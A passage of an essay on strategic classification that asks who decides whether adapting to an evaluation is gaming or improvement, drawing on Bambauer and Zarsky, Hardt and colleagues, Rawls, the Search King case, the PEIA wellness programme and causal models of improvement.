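# Gaming or Improvement: Who Decides Which Adaptations Are Legitimate

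## What counts as gaming a measure and what counts as improving

When people learn how they will be judged and change something to get a better result, the change may be called "gaming" or "improvement." A student who wants a university place can study more, or can switch schools to get a better class ranking. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of the computer science on the subject, classes studying as improvement and switching schools as gaming, and most people would agree. But "improvement" is also a term of praise and "gaming" a term of blame, and which one is applied tends to depend on the interests of whoever runs the evaluation. That raises the question of whose aims should determine which changes count as legitimate.

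### Why people can adapt to a proxy

The operator of an evaluation is the person or institution that designs and runs it, such as a bank, an employer or an admissions office. The subject is the person or organisation being evaluated. The target is the quality the operator wants to detect, such as skill, health or ability to repay. A proxy is a measurable feature the operator uses to estimate the target. An adaptation is any change a subject makes to get a better result, and the term implies neither praise nor blame.

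Operators need proxies because they cannot observe the target itself. In *The Algorithm Game*, law professors Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) start from the choice an operator faces when there is not enough of something for everyone. It can hold a lottery or run a queue, which both ignore merit, or it can judge between people, which requires estimating something it cannot observe directly. A lender, for example, cares whether an applicant will repay, but cannot know this in advance. Drunk driving laws aim to prevent impaired driving, but police measure alcohol in breath or blood, which is a very close but imperfect substitute for impairment. Replacing the machine with a human does not help, since an interviewer who goes on instinct also relies on proxies, only less consistently.

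There is always some gap between proxy and target, and a subject can try to move the proxy alone. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) founded the branch of machine learning of that name, which studies decision rules whose subjects adapt to them. It opens with the example of the number of books in a family's home, which correlates highly with a child's success at school. A school that admitted pupils on this basis could expect parents to buy books and leave them unread in the attic. The paper models the situation as a game between two players. The operator publishes a rule, and the subject looks for the cheapest change that would turn a rejection into an acceptance. Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs the price of 50 books. The subject makes the change if it costs less than the gain from being accepted. The paper values acceptance at +1 and rejection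 at −1, so any such change that costs less than 2 is worth making.

Even when subjects can adapt in principle, few may do so. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), who argue against keeping algorithms secret, conclude that people can game them only in a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. Whether they can depends largely on how closely the proxy tracks the factors that ought to decide the outcome and how easily people can change it. Few people, for example, will move house to raise a score. Pressure on a proxy also doesn't always ruin it. *Goodhart's law* is the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a goal, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out formally how far it holds. In some cases the target keeps increasing as scores rise. In others the correlation disappears, and in the worst case raising the score drives the target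 to its minimum.

Many employers now use language models to screen résumés, and many applicants use them to write résumés. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that a screening model can favour résumés written with that model, and *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found such a preference independent of candidate quality. An applicant who learns which model the employer uses, and rewrites the résumé with it, may score higher without being any better at the job.

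### The fitness tracker and the dog

Bambauer and Zarsky define gaming as a purposeful change in the subject's behaviour that alters the algorithm's estimate without changing the "key characteristic", their name for the target. Their example is an algorithm that estimates a person's health from food purchases and the readings of a Fitbit, a wearable step counter. If a subject who knows this starts to exercise regularly and eat well to raise the score, the subject's health improves along with the estimate, so this is not gaming, despite the motive. If the subject instead buys carrots without eating them and straps the Fitbit to the dog while watching television, this is gaming, because the estimate rises but the subject is no healthier.

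Motive has very little bearing on whether an adaptation counts as gaming or improvement. A person who takes up running purely to please an insurer has improved. As for the subject's state of mind, the definition of gaming requires only a knowing attempt to affect the proxy, with or without malice. A job applicant who uses the same language model as the employer out of habit gets the same advantage as one who deliberately chose the matching model, but only the second applicant has gamed the measure.

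The line between gaming and improving is also less clear than the examples of the dog and the jogger suggest. Someone who walks to the shop to buy the carrots gets a little exercise. Bambauer and Zarsky say in a footnote that a marginal gain in health does not change the verdict if it is trivial next to the gain in the estimate. The test therefore compares the two gains, and someone has to decide how small a health gain must be to count as trivial. In another footnote they admit that, for simplicity, they pretend there is a true and objective version of the world to compare the estimate with. This does little harm when the estimate is of physical fitness, but it hides a good deal of the disagreement when the estimate is of "merit" or "employability".

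Bambauer and Zarsky say they use "gaming" neutrally, as game theory does. In their view, everybody games, and the motives run "from parasitic, to benign, to downright noble". High-school students take crash courses for the SAT, the American college entrance test. Would-be home buyers start using credit cards to build a repayment history, and sober drivers avoid the main roads on New Year's Eve because of the police checkpoints. But Bambauer and Zarsky acknowledge that the word often suggests cheating. They also think it fair to assume that people will call it cheating when low-status people game and shrewdness when high-status people do. They offer no evidence for this, but if they are right, people who use the word in earnest are often not applying anything like the neutral definition.

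Their neutrality is also limited on the operator's side. They defend gaming as an exercise of autonomy and sometimes as a protest, but they assume throughout that the operator's proxies are legal and ethical. They treat evaluations that use illegal or unethical proxies as outside their project, even though accusations of gaming are most open to dispute in those cases.

### Good and bad for the operator

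Computer scientists draw nearly the same distinction. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) call an adaptation improvement if it causes the target to rise, and gaming if it changes the prediction without changing the target. They consider this equivalent in substance to Bambauer and Zarsky's distinction. They concede, however, that the labels often reflect a moral judgement that gaming is bad and improvement is good, usually "from the perspective of the system operator".

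Miller and colleagues make this concession in two sentences of their review of related work and do not argue for it, but other work in the field supports it. Hardt and colleagues describe gaming as the use of methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules but that bring an "unintended advantage". The parents with the attic intended their advantage, so "unintended" can only mean that the operator did not intend it. In Podimata's survey, one of the three main strands of research adopts the decision-maker's viewpoint and assumes that subjects always try to game the rule. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes gaming as adaptation that only adds false positives, meaning people whom the institution accepts but would have done better to reject.

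*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models a firm that accepts everyone above a threshold, and subjects who can either manipulate their features or undertake what the paper calls "genuine improvement". A firm that anticipates this behaviour sets a higher threshold than a firm that does not, which gives unqualified subjects less reason to manipulate and qualified subjects more. Both effects benefit the firm, so it has reason to object to manipulation by unqualified subjects but not to manipulation that gets qualified subjects over the higher threshold.

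An operator that wants accurate predictions will naturally count errors from its own side, and there is nothing improper in this as engineering. The trouble starts when someone takes the word "gaming" from the model and uses it in a dispute with a real applicant or patient. "You gamed it" then sounds like a charge of wrongdoing, but it establishes only that the operator's estimate went up and the target did not. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) observes that the standing of such moral judgements often depends on the standing of the evaluation itself.

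### Four questions under one label

A person who calls an adaptation gaming, and means it as a criticism, has answered four questions at once, or has skipped some of them:

1. What did the adaptation do to the target and to the proxy?
2. Whose aim sets the target?
3. Who has the authority to apply the label and to penalise?
4. Was the act permissible?

What the adaptation did is a question of fact, though the facts can be hard to get. Bambauer and Zarsky's definition covers only this question, not the other three. The answer is clear in the dog example because the dog's walk does nothing for the person's arteries.

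But nobody can check the facts until someone has said what the target is. Bambauer and Zarsky discuss job applicants who stop posting embarrassing photographs because employers look at social media. If the employer wants people with caution and good judgement, an applicant whose restraint reflects those qualities is not gaming, but one whose identical restraint merely hides antisocial behaviour that the employer wanted to know about is. Here the employer's aim sets the target, and one could ask why it should. Some definitions use harm to society instead, and would classify the same conduct differently.

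Recognising that someone is gaming a measure does not give a person the authority to penalise them. A neighbour who sees a dog wearing its owner's Fitbit may understand what is going on, but has no authority to deduct the owner's points. An insurer may have that authority under a contract, but the contract does not make it any fairer for the insurer to judge disputed cases when its own money is at stake.

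Finally, whether an adaptation is permissible depends on whether the subject lied, who was harmed, what the subject had agreed to, and whether the operator was entitled to ask in the first place. Even the dog wearing the step counter is hard to classify. Bambauer and Zarsky note that one can see the trick as a false report, because the programme assumes that the device is on its owner, or as only a change of conduct, because the steps really occurred and the device counted them correctly. Anyone who thinks that gaming is wrong because it is deceitful has to choose between these readings. If "gaming" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that, like "cruel", seems to describe and evaluate at once, it is unsurprising that people slide from a finding about steps to a judgement of character.

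### When the answers come apart

Some gaming may be permissible. American health care payers decide what to cover based partly on what physicians report. A physician who exaggerates how ill a patient is changes the report without changing the illness, which is gaming by Bambauer and Zarsky's definition and also a lie. *Study: MDs misrepresent symptoms for payment*, from Relias Media, describes a survey that Matthew Wynia of the American Medical Association's Institute of Ethics published in 2000. Some physicians reported exaggerating the severity of patients' conditions so that the patients could avoid early discharge from hospital. In the survey, 28.5% agreed that it was necessary to game the system to provide high-quality care, and 15.3% agreed that doing so for patients' benefit was generally ethical. At least 13% therefore thought gaming was necessary but did not agree that it was generally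 ethical.

A survey cannot settle who is right. Suppose the payer's rule would send home a patient who plainly needs two more nights, and an appeal would take a week. The physician has a reason to exaggerate the patient's condition, and if the target is the patient's need for care, exaggerating even brings the payer's decision closer to it. The physician also has reasons not to, since other patients may be worse off and exaggerating breaks an agreement. The act can be called "gaming" whether or not it is justified, so the word does not settle the question.

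An improvement can be objectionable when an operator demands it. PEIA, the insurer of West Virginia's public employees, planned to run its wellness programme through Go365, a points platform from the company Humana. According to the slides for PEIA's *Benefit Coordinator Quarterly Workshop* (2018), members were to collect 3,000 points. They could earn one point per 1,000 steps on a tracker, five for every fifteen minutes at a raised heart rate, and 800 for a body mass index within range. The plan proposed a penalty of $25 a month on premiums. Four days after the workshop, Governor Jim Justice cited "numerous concerns" and made the programme voluntary, with no penalty, according to the West Virginia Office of the Governor's *Gov. Justice recommends changes to PEIA's Go365* (2018).

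A teacher can accept that more exercise would do her good, and that the points would track a real gain, and still object that her insurer has no authority to charge her for keeping her weight and heart rate to herself. She might also have asked what the target was. According to the slides, PEIA's primary focus was increasing members' knowledge of their own health, and a blood test serves that aim whatever the result. PEIA (2018) cancelled the Go365 contract that March because the rewards had become taxable and it thought the programme not worth paying for without them. But it kept an extra $500 deductible for members whose numbers fell outside set ranges, unless a physician certified a clinical reason. A member who took the test, read the results and changed nothing would have gained the knowledge PEIA wanted members to have, and could still have owed the $500.

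Go365 members earned ten points a day for checking in at a partner gym, the same as for walking 10,000 steps. A member who checked in every morning and went straight home would have been gaming the programme on Bambauer and Zarsky's definition. Whether she would also have been wrong to do so depends a good deal on whether PEIA was entitled to put a price on the points.

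## The view that the operator decides

An insurer accused of overreaching with its points programme might answer that it was entitled to decide what its points were worth. On this view, an adaptation is improvement if it serves the operator's purpose, and gaming if it satisfies the rule while defeating that purpose. In *Gaming the System*, which attempts to define gaming, the computer scientist Hill describes a club that admits members by set criteria because it wants a certain kind of person. An applicant who meets the criteria without being that kind of person has gamed the club. Hill calls this applicant a "transgressor", though the applicant broke no rule. "Intention matters," Hill writes, meaning the intention of the people who designed the system.

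There are good reasons to hold this view. The operator wrote the rule, and could have written a different one or held a lottery. It also bears the losses from its mistakes, as when a bank lends to someone with an inflated score who then defaults. And it usually knows the rule's purpose better than anyone else. The bank knows whether it is worried about default, fraud or both, while the applicant sees only a form. If applicants could decide what the score was for, each would pick the purpose that suited their application.

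The operator also protects people who did not adapt. If a school with thirty places favours pupils with many books at home, a family that buys books nobody reads may take a place from a better pupil whose parents bought none. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) mention a more serious case in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. Aid organisations use machine learning to decide where to send help after a disaster, and people who game the system tie up supplies that others need more. The harm to others is probably the operator's best argument, because it gives subjects a reason not to game the system even if they care nothing for the operator.

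### What a rule-maker can define

*Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), by the philosopher John Rawls, offers some of the best support for the operator, though it is not about evaluations. Rawls was defending utilitarianism, the view that morality consists in producing the best consequences. Critics objected that a utilitarian would have to break a promise whenever breaking it did slightly more good. Rawls replied that they had confused two kinds of rule. Some rules summarise past decisions, and anyone may set one aside when a case is unusual. Other rules define a practice, and the acts they describe do not exist without it. A person can throw a ball or swing a piece of wood anywhere, but can only steal a base or strike out in a game of baseball. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole has not understood the game. He can campaign to change the rules, but then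 he is acting as a reformer rather than a player.

Passing a test and ranking third are moves of this kind. An applicant who scores 58 when the pass mark is 60 has not passed, however much good it would do to admit her. She may argue that the mark should be 55, but she cannot treat it as 55 in the meantime. So Rawls's account does give the operator authority over what counts as a pass.

This view does not give the operator authority over everything the operator hoped for. Rawls considers it essential that people publicly know a practice's rules and understand them as definitive. If a school publishes a rule about the number of books at home, its hope that somebody reads them is not part of the rule, so the parents with the attic have made a valid move. The school could add a requirement that the child has read the books, and then the books in the attic would no longer be enough.

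Buying books, taking up running and opening a credit card are also more like throwing a ball than stealing a base. People did these things before anyone scored them, and an evaluation cannot make them right or wrong by definition. Rawls warned that nothing in his argument implies that people should accept their society's practices, and he thought that practices define relatively few of the actions of moral life.

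### A ranking as the operator's opinion

American law gives operators more room than Rawls does, at least when the operator is a search engine. Samson's *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc* summarises a case about an advertising network that a company called Search King launched in 2002. The network placed its clients' advertisements and links on sites that scored highly on PageRank, Google's measure of a web page's significance. Links from such sites raise the rank of the pages they point to, so clients could gain rank as well as readers. Search King's chief executive told InternetNews, in *Search Engine Marketer Ad Network Sues Google*, that his company's PageRank fell from seven to four within 30 days of the launch. Google said that Search King's sales undermined the "integrity" of the ranking system. The company sued Google for interference with its customer contracts and asked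 the court to order Google to restore Search King's old rankings.

In January 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma ruled against Search King in its suit against Google. It held that a PageRank is an opinion about the significance of a website, that the First Amendment protects such opinions, and that Google could not be liable unless the opinion was "provably false". The court did not find the rank false, even though Google conceded that it had deliberately set it lower than its normal algorithm would have. It also held that Google "owes no duty to rank, or refrain from ranking" any site. Pinsent Masons' *Google wins search rankings case* reports that the court dismissed the suit that May. Search King had its PageRank back by November 2002 but had continued the suit "as a matter of principle".

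Courts mostly ruled the same way in later cases. *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results*, which argues the search engines' side, cites a second, similar federal ruling, *Langdon v. Google*. But in 2016 a court in Florida let a company called e-ventures proceed with a suit over Google's removal of its sites. According to Techdirt's *Court Says Google Doesn't Have A First Amendment Right* (2016), the court agreed that the law protects rankings, but treated Google's statements about why it removes sites as a separate matter. A law professor quoted in Fordham Law News' *Google Search Engine Suit in Florida Raises Questions* warned that e-ventures' victory might be "ephemeral", and Google won the case the following year.

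Search King's lawyer objected that Google had patented PageRank and presented it as objective, and he wondered how anyone could "invent" an opinion. Princeton CITP's *No Injunction for SearchKing* (2003), which quotes his comment, sees no contradiction. That seems right, since a wine critic's score is still an opinion if the critic uses a scoring sheet. But the objection makes it harder to accuse Search King of gaming PageRank. Saying that someone gamed a score implies that the score now misrepresents something, and if a PageRank is "inherently subjective", as the court held, it is hard to say what Search King's links made it misrepresent. Google could reply that people can mislead a critic too, but that would be a complaint about deception, and Google would need evidence that Search King deceived someone.

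The court ruled only on what Google was free to do to Search King, a competitor for advertising. It did not need to decide whether Search King had done anything wrong by selling the links.

### How strategic classification counts success

The operator's standpoint is built into the standard model of strategic classification through the definition of success. Hardt and colleagues call the two players in their game "Jury" (the operator) and "Contestant" (the subject). In their notation, *f* is the published rule, *x* is the subject's original features, Δ(*x*) is the features after adapting, and *c* is the cost of the change. The true answer, such as whether a pupil will do well, is *h*(*x*). The payoffs are:

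- Jury: the probability that *h*(*x*) = *f*(Δ(*x*))
- Contestant: the average of *f*(Δ(*x*)) − *c*(*x*, Δ(*x*))

Jury therefore wants the rule to give the true answer after everyone has adapted. Economists call this a Stackelberg game because one player commits to a move and the other responds to it.

In the model, the true answer depends on *x*, the features before the change, so nothing a subject does can count as improvement. A pupil who acquires 50 more books and reads them all counts as no more promising than before. The cost *c* appears only in Contestant's payoff, so Jury's success is unchanged even if a rule forces every good applicant to spend a month's wages on looking good.

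The robustness research that Podimata surveys also assumes that adaptation does not change the true answer. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still describes the common formulation as a game in which Jury maximises its own utility while allowing for Contestant's response.

Hardt and colleagues had a good reason to build the model this way. Operators often keep their rules secret for fear of gaming, but secrets leak, and outsiders can work out a rule by watching its decisions. The researchers therefore looked for rules that still work after an operator publishes them. For one natural class of costs, which includes the price of books, they give an efficient method that comes as close as the operator likes to the best achievable accuracy. For costs in general, even getting close is computationally intractable. They tested the method on spam from Apontador, a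 Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little. Few people would object to a filter that ignores the burden it puts on spammers, but ignoring that burden is harder to defend when the subjects are applying for loans.

### Raising the bar from 60 to 70

A small example shows who bears the costs. Suppose people are qualified if they score 60 or more before adapting, and acceptance is worth $100 to everyone. Members of group A can buy extra points for $10 each, perhaps through a coaching course, while members of group B pay $20. A member of A will therefore buy up to 10 points and a member of B up to 5. The points do not make anyone more qualified, and the operator must use the same cutoff score for both groups.

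If the bar stays at 60, members of A pass with a true score of at least 50 and members of B with at least 55, and many of those who pass are unqualified. An operator that anticipates this will raise the bar. The table shows the effect of raising it. The last column assumes that the qualified members of each group are spread evenly between 60 and 100.

| Bar | Lowest true score that passes | Mistakes | Average cost of passing for the qualified |
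|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A: 50, B: 55 | Unqualified members of both groups pass | A: $0, B: $0 |
| 65 | A: 55, B: 60 | Unqualified members of A pass | A: $3.13, B: $6.25 |
| 70 | A: 60, B: 65 | Qualified members of B fail | A: $12.50, B: $25 |

With the cutoff at 70, the operator classifies everyone in group A correctly. Someone with a true score of 60 can just afford the ten points they need, and someone with 59 can't afford eleven. But every member of A between 60 and 70 has to pay for a result they already deserved. A member of B with a true score of 63 would need seven points, which would cost her $140. The prize is worth only $100, so she doesn't buy them and fails. Members of B between 65 and 70 can still pass, but each point costs them twice as much as it costs members of A.

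*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves that this pattern is general. In its model, two groups face different costs, and the operator knows those costs but must publish one rule for everyone. In the example, an operator that cares about accuracy would not set the bar below 65, because that would admit more unqualified people without admitting any more qualified ones. It would not set the bar above 70 either, because it would then start rejecting qualified members of A. Anywhere in between, its mistakes all favour group A. At 67, it wrongly accepts members of A from 57 to 60 and wrongly rejects members of B from 60 to 62. This holds however the operator weighs the two kinds of mistake. The paper proves the same pattern for several features instead of one score when costs are linear.

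Where the operator sets the bar depends partly on how the cost of each further point changes. In the example, the mistakes span five points wherever the bar is set, so an operator that minds both kinds equally, and faces two groups of the same size with evenly spread scores, has no reason to prefer 65 to 70. Hu and colleagues show that if each further point costs more than the last, and the groups' costs stay in proportion, such an operator picks the top of the range. If each further point costs less, it picks the bottom. Either way, an operator that applies a neutral rule and sincerely wants accuracy makes errors that favour the group with lower costs. Hu and colleagues count time, information and social access as costs, as well as money. Their running example is test preparation for the SAT, which is easier for wealthier students to get.

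Milli and colleagues study the last column of the table. They define *social burden* as the least cost at which a qualified person could pass, averaged over all qualified people. The measure includes people who would rather fail than pay, so the woman who scored 63 adds her $140 to group B's total. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, the burden never falls as the bar rises. The operator's accuracy rises up to a certain bar and falls beyond it. An operator that ignores gaming sets a lower bar than that, the one that would be best if nobody adapted. Any gain in accuracy over this lower bar brings a heavier burden on qualified people.

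Raising the bar also widens the gap in burden between groups if group B pays a fixed multiple of what group A pays and the qualified members of both start with the same scores. In the example, raising the bar from 65 to 70 increases the gap from about $3 to $12.50. Milli and colleagues find the same effect when costs are equal but the qualified members of one group tend to have lower scores.

They illustrate this with 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Among borrowers who repaid their debts, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. They then made assumptions about how hard it is to gain each extra point. Under these assumptions, the gap in burden widened as the lending threshold rose, and it widened faster when points were harder to gain. The difference in scores comes from data, but the study did not observe anyone trying to raise a score.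 It shows that the conditions for the effect exist in lending, but does not measure how large the effect is.

Milli and colleagues criticise earlier work as "institution-centric", but they don't conclude that the operator should ignore gaming. They recommend a bar between the two extremes. Scarce supplies are a reason to raise the bar in the disaster case, but people in real need may find it very hard to change how they look to the algorithm, so there is also a reason to keep it low. They suggest raising the bar slowly if people are slow to learn how to game the rule. They also limit their conclusion to pure gaming, and say the burden on everyone else might be acceptable if a strict rule led unqualified people to become qualified.

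Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, study whether operators left to themselves would settle on a moderate bar. They model many lenders and borrowers who adjust to one another over time, with successful strategies spreading. The lenders tend to become strict, which puts a heavy burden on borrowers. Better detection of faked information reduces that burden, as does recourse, which means telling rejected applicants what they could change to be accepted. Retraining the algorithm more often can make matters worse, leaving a population in which unqualified borrowers game it successfully. Podimata describes a result by Braverman and Garg (2020) in which noisier information about subjects can improve both accuracy and fairness, so the trade-off between the two is avoidable in some models.

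### When a subsidy makes things worse

If unequal costs are the problem, the operator could pay part of group B's costs. Suppose the bar is at 65 and the operator covers half the price for B, so that B, like A, pays $10 a point. Both groups can now afford ten points, so the operator can eliminate its mistakes by moving the bar to 70. Only the operator gains, at the subjects' expense. A member of B with a true score of 62 used to buy three points for $60 and now has to buy eight for $80. One with a true score of 68 used to pass without paying and now pays $20. Qualified members of A also pay more, and the unqualified members of A who used to pass now fail.

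Hu and colleagues prove that such cases exist when the operator chooses the subsidy and the bar together to suit itself. In one example, the operator pays about 44% of group B's costs and raises the bar from about 0.40 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Before the subsidy, it made no mistakes about group B. Afterwards, it rejects some qualified members of B, those who still pass pay more than they did without the help, and nobody in either group is better off.

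The theorem shows that this can happen but gives little indication of how often. In the example, if the bar had been at 70 from the start, the same subsidy would have helped group B a great deal. Members between 60 and 65 would have passed for the first time, and those between 65 and 70 would have paid half as much. Hu and colleagues note that a conscientious operator can prevent the harm by offering the subsidy and leaving the bar alone. But with the bar at 65 and the subsidy in place, unqualified members of B from 55 upwards would pass too. The operator would have to give up some accuracy for the sake of its subjects, and the usual definition of success gives it no reason to.

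*To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) is more favorable to subsidies, finding that they increase the share of people who take up recourse and never raise the social cost. The subsidy it studies lowers the cost of recourse but not of manipulation. The finding also treats the options that the operator has revealed to applicants as fixed, whereas the operator in Hu and colleagues' model can offer a subsidy and then raise the standard that applicants must meet.

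### From a right to set rules to a duty to respect them

Even if the operator is entitled to choose its bar, raise it, and call the resulting score its opinion, a person who frustrates its expectations hasn't necessarily done something wrong. A supermarket may sell milk at a loss, hoping that customers will buy other things too. A customer who buys only the milk defeats the purpose of the offer, but nobody would call this misconduct. The right to make an offer doesn't oblige other people to respond as the seller hoped.

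Even failing to meet the terms of a rule is often not an offence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Let ’em Play* gives an example from baseball. When a pitch misses the strike zone, the umpire calls a "ball", which is bad for the pitcher but doesn't mean the pitcher has committed an infraction. The post connects this to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between rules that impose duties and rules that set out how to achieve something, such as making a valid will. Someone who gets the formalities wrong has no valid will but hasn't broken the law. Likewise, an insurer that discovers the dog can decline to count the dog's steps. That is a decision about what the steps are worth, and it needs much less justification than a penalty.

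"Expectation" is also ambiguous, because an operator can predict that people will adapt or demand that they don't. The operator that set the bar at 70 predicted that they would. Its rule is accurate for group A only because qualified members between 60 and 70 buy points. If they all refrained out of respect for the operator's purpose, it would mistakenly reject them all. A member of A with a true score of 62 who buys eight points is gaming in the basic sense, since her score rises and her ability does not. But the operator relied on her to do this when it set the bar, so it would be odd for it to reproach her.

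This view faces a further difficulty when the purpose is unwritten. Hill worries that an applicant might satisfy both the criteria and, "technically", the goal, and still make the designers "recoil in dismay". If their dismay is enough to make the adaptation illegitimate, the designers are deciding what their purpose was after seeing who got in. Hart called a game in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is "scorer's discretion". *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains that he accepted that judges have some discretion but denied that this turns law into a game of that kind. An operator that can decide its purpose after the event has no such limit on its discretion, and its subjects have no way to comply in advance.

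The operator's best reply is to find another source for the missing duty, which could start with fair warning. If an insurer says plainly that members must wear their own trackers, the dog's owner can hardly claim surprise. This is a good reply, but it turns the trick into a breach of a stated rule, and Hardt and colleagues define gaming as conduct that breaks no rule. It also requires the operator to publish what it wants as well as how it scores. Most of the theory assumes that subjects know the scoring rule exactly, and *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) identifies this as a key assumption of the field, but Podimata notes that real subjects seldom have full information. Someone who has to guess the rule from other people's results has had little warning of its purpose.

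The operator could also point out that nobody has to take part. A person who signs up to a programme and promises to follow its spirit has given up some freedom to decide case by case. Rawls supports the operator here, since he argued that the point of promising is to bind one's future choices, so a promisor cannot justify breaking a promise by saying that doing so was best on the whole. The strength of this argument depends on whether people made a promise and could realistically have refused. A chess club can say that its members chose to join, but a lender has a weaker case because people who need a mortgage cannot easily avoid having a credit score. Google ranks websites whether or not they have agreed to anything. The court in *Search King* found that Google owed the ranked sites no duty, so it is not obvious why those sites should have a duty to Google.

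The remaining objection to gaming is that it harms rivals. Hill quotes a definition from the reference site WhatIs that describes gaming as seeking "an advantage over other users". When places are limited, the harm can be serious. But a student who studies harder also takes a place from somebody, and no one thinks she should stop. The complaint has to be that a less qualified person displaced a more qualified one, which is true of only some gaming. It is not true of the woman with the 62 if the person she displaces has a 58. The standard model does not include this harm, because Jury has no fixed number of places and accepting one person never means rejecting another. Other subjects suffer in the model only because the operator responds to gaming by raising the threshold for acceptance.

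If nobody adapted, the operator could leave the bar at 60, every qualified person would pass without spending anything, and the operator would make no mistakes. Hu and colleagues prove that in some cases the operator and both groups would all prefer a world where adaptation was impossible. So the operator can fairly say that each person who games the score helps make the evaluation more expensive for everyone else, and that people have reason to hold back together. This is a better argument than appealing to the operator's intentions, but it depends on the operator keeping the bar at 60. Once the bar is at 70, a qualified applicant with a 62 loses her place if she holds back, and doing so saves nobody any money.

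## The view that cause and effect decide

If an operator's hopes decide what counts as gaming, the operator can revise them after seeing who got in. On a rival view, the distinction is factual and depends on whether an adaptation changed the target or only the prediction, whatever the operator hopes. Góis and colleagues call strategic classification "inherently a causal problem" for this reason.

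Whether an adaptation brings real improvement matters a good deal to the people being judged. In the earlier example, members of group A could buy up to ten points from a coaching course, and the operator raised its bar from 60 to 70 because the points made nobody more qualified. Suppose instead that the course taught the skill and everything else about it stayed the same. Someone who scored 50 and bought ten points would then be qualified at 60. With the bar at 60, the operator would make no mistakes about either group and would have no reason to raise it.

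Real courses presumably do some of each. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) study rules for subjects whose adaptations can make them more likely to be qualified. They prove that, with a single score, the most accurate bar is at least as high as the best bar for people who never adapt and no higher than the best bar for people who only game.

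### Does contributing build skill or reveal it?

Miller and colleagues use the example of a software company that screens job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects, which anyone may help to write. Applicants find this out and contribute more. Whether they are gaming the screen depends on why contributions and skill go together. Contributing may be good practice that makes programmers more skilled, or skilled programmers may simply contribute more, in which case the extra contributions don't improve anyone's skill.

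A causal graph is a drawing of such a hypothesis, with a point for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. If skill leads people to contribute, the arrow runs from skill to contributions, and if contributing builds skill, it runs the other way. The company's records would show skilled applicants with long lists of contributions under either graph.

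The graphs predict different results from an *intervention*, which means setting a variable from outside and letting everything downstream of it respond. An applicant who adapts is intervening on herself in a small way. Suppose the company picked half of a group of programmers at random, paid them to contribute for six months and then tested everyone. If contributing builds skill, the paid half should do better on the test. If skill leads to contributing but not the reverse, the two halves should do equally well, because changing an effect doesn't change its cause.

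An operator usually cannot determine which causal graph is right from data collected without an intervention. Kusner and Loftus give the example of records about who gets a work visa, in an essay that opens Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Records from a world where religion affects the decision could look identical to records from a world where it doesn't. Choosing between the graphs also requires experiments, expert knowledge or assumptions.

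In practice, contributing probably both reveals skill and builds it. Miller and colleagues use only graphs without loops, so a modeller who believed this would need one variable for this year's skill, which leads to contributions, and another for next year's skill, which results from them. The company would also have to say which year's skill it was hiring for.

### Improvement as an average effect

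Miller and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let *Y* be the target, *f* the operator's rule, and Δ(*x*, *f*) the features that a person who starts with features *x* adopts in response to the rule. The improvement that the rule brings about is

*I*(*f*) = E[*Y* if *X* were set to Δ(*x*, *f*)] − E[*Y*]

where E means the average over the population. In words, it is the average level of the target after everyone has adapted, minus the average level before. The first term asks what would happen to these same people, given the features they started with. It doesn't ask how people who already had the new features turned out, which is what ordinary records would show. If *I*(*f*) is above zero, the rule "incentivizes improvement", and otherwise it "incentivizes gaming".

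This definition classifies rules, not people. Suppose ten applicants respond to the company's screen. Three take up serious projects and gain four points of skill each, while seven pad their profiles and gain nothing. The average gain is 1.2 points, so the rule incentivises improvement even though most applicants gamed it. Miller and colleagues also define improvement for people with given features, but this is still an average over everyone who started with the same features. Accusing a particular applicant of gaming requires evidence of what she did and how it affected her skill.

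The formula is also stricter than the informal definition. If a rule used only age, applicants would have nothing to change, so *I*(*f*) would be exactly zero and the rule would count as incentivising gaming, even though nobody had done anything. The informal definition avoids this because it requires the prediction to change, whereas the formula doesn't include the prediction.

### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

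Operators often guess wrong about which incentives will work. Miller and colleagues mention employers who reward punctuality to raise productivity, a plausible idea that the evidence they cite does not support. They also prove that anyone who could reliably design incentives for improvement could discover causes.

The proof is easier to follow with an imaginary consultant, who is given data on a population and the effort each possible change takes. The consultant either produces a rule that raises the target on average or correctly reports that none exists. Suppose contributions and skill are directly linked, but nobody knows which causes the other. The consultant is asked for a rule that raises skill in a population where changing one's contributions takes no effort and changing anything else takes more effort than any rule's reward could justify. The consultant must supply a rule if contributions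 build skill, and must report that none exists if skill only leads to contributions. The answer therefore shows which causes the other, and asking once about each link gives the direction of every arrow in the causal graph. Data alone generally can't determine these directions, so the consultant must have had causal knowledge from some other source.

The theorem assumes that wherever one variable affects another, some change to the cause would raise the effect on average. Miller and colleagues show that this holds for a large class of models, but not all. If contributing helped some applicants and harmed others at random, and the effects cancelled out, contributing would affect skill without giving the company any way to raise average skill.

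The result is less discouraging than the summary "incentive design is as hard as causal discovery" can make it sound. Miller and colleagues say their theorems are "not hardness results per se". Causal discovery is sometimes easy, and a six-month trial would settle the question about contributions. An operator might also guess right, but no method that works from correlations alone is reliable.

### A rule that changes sides

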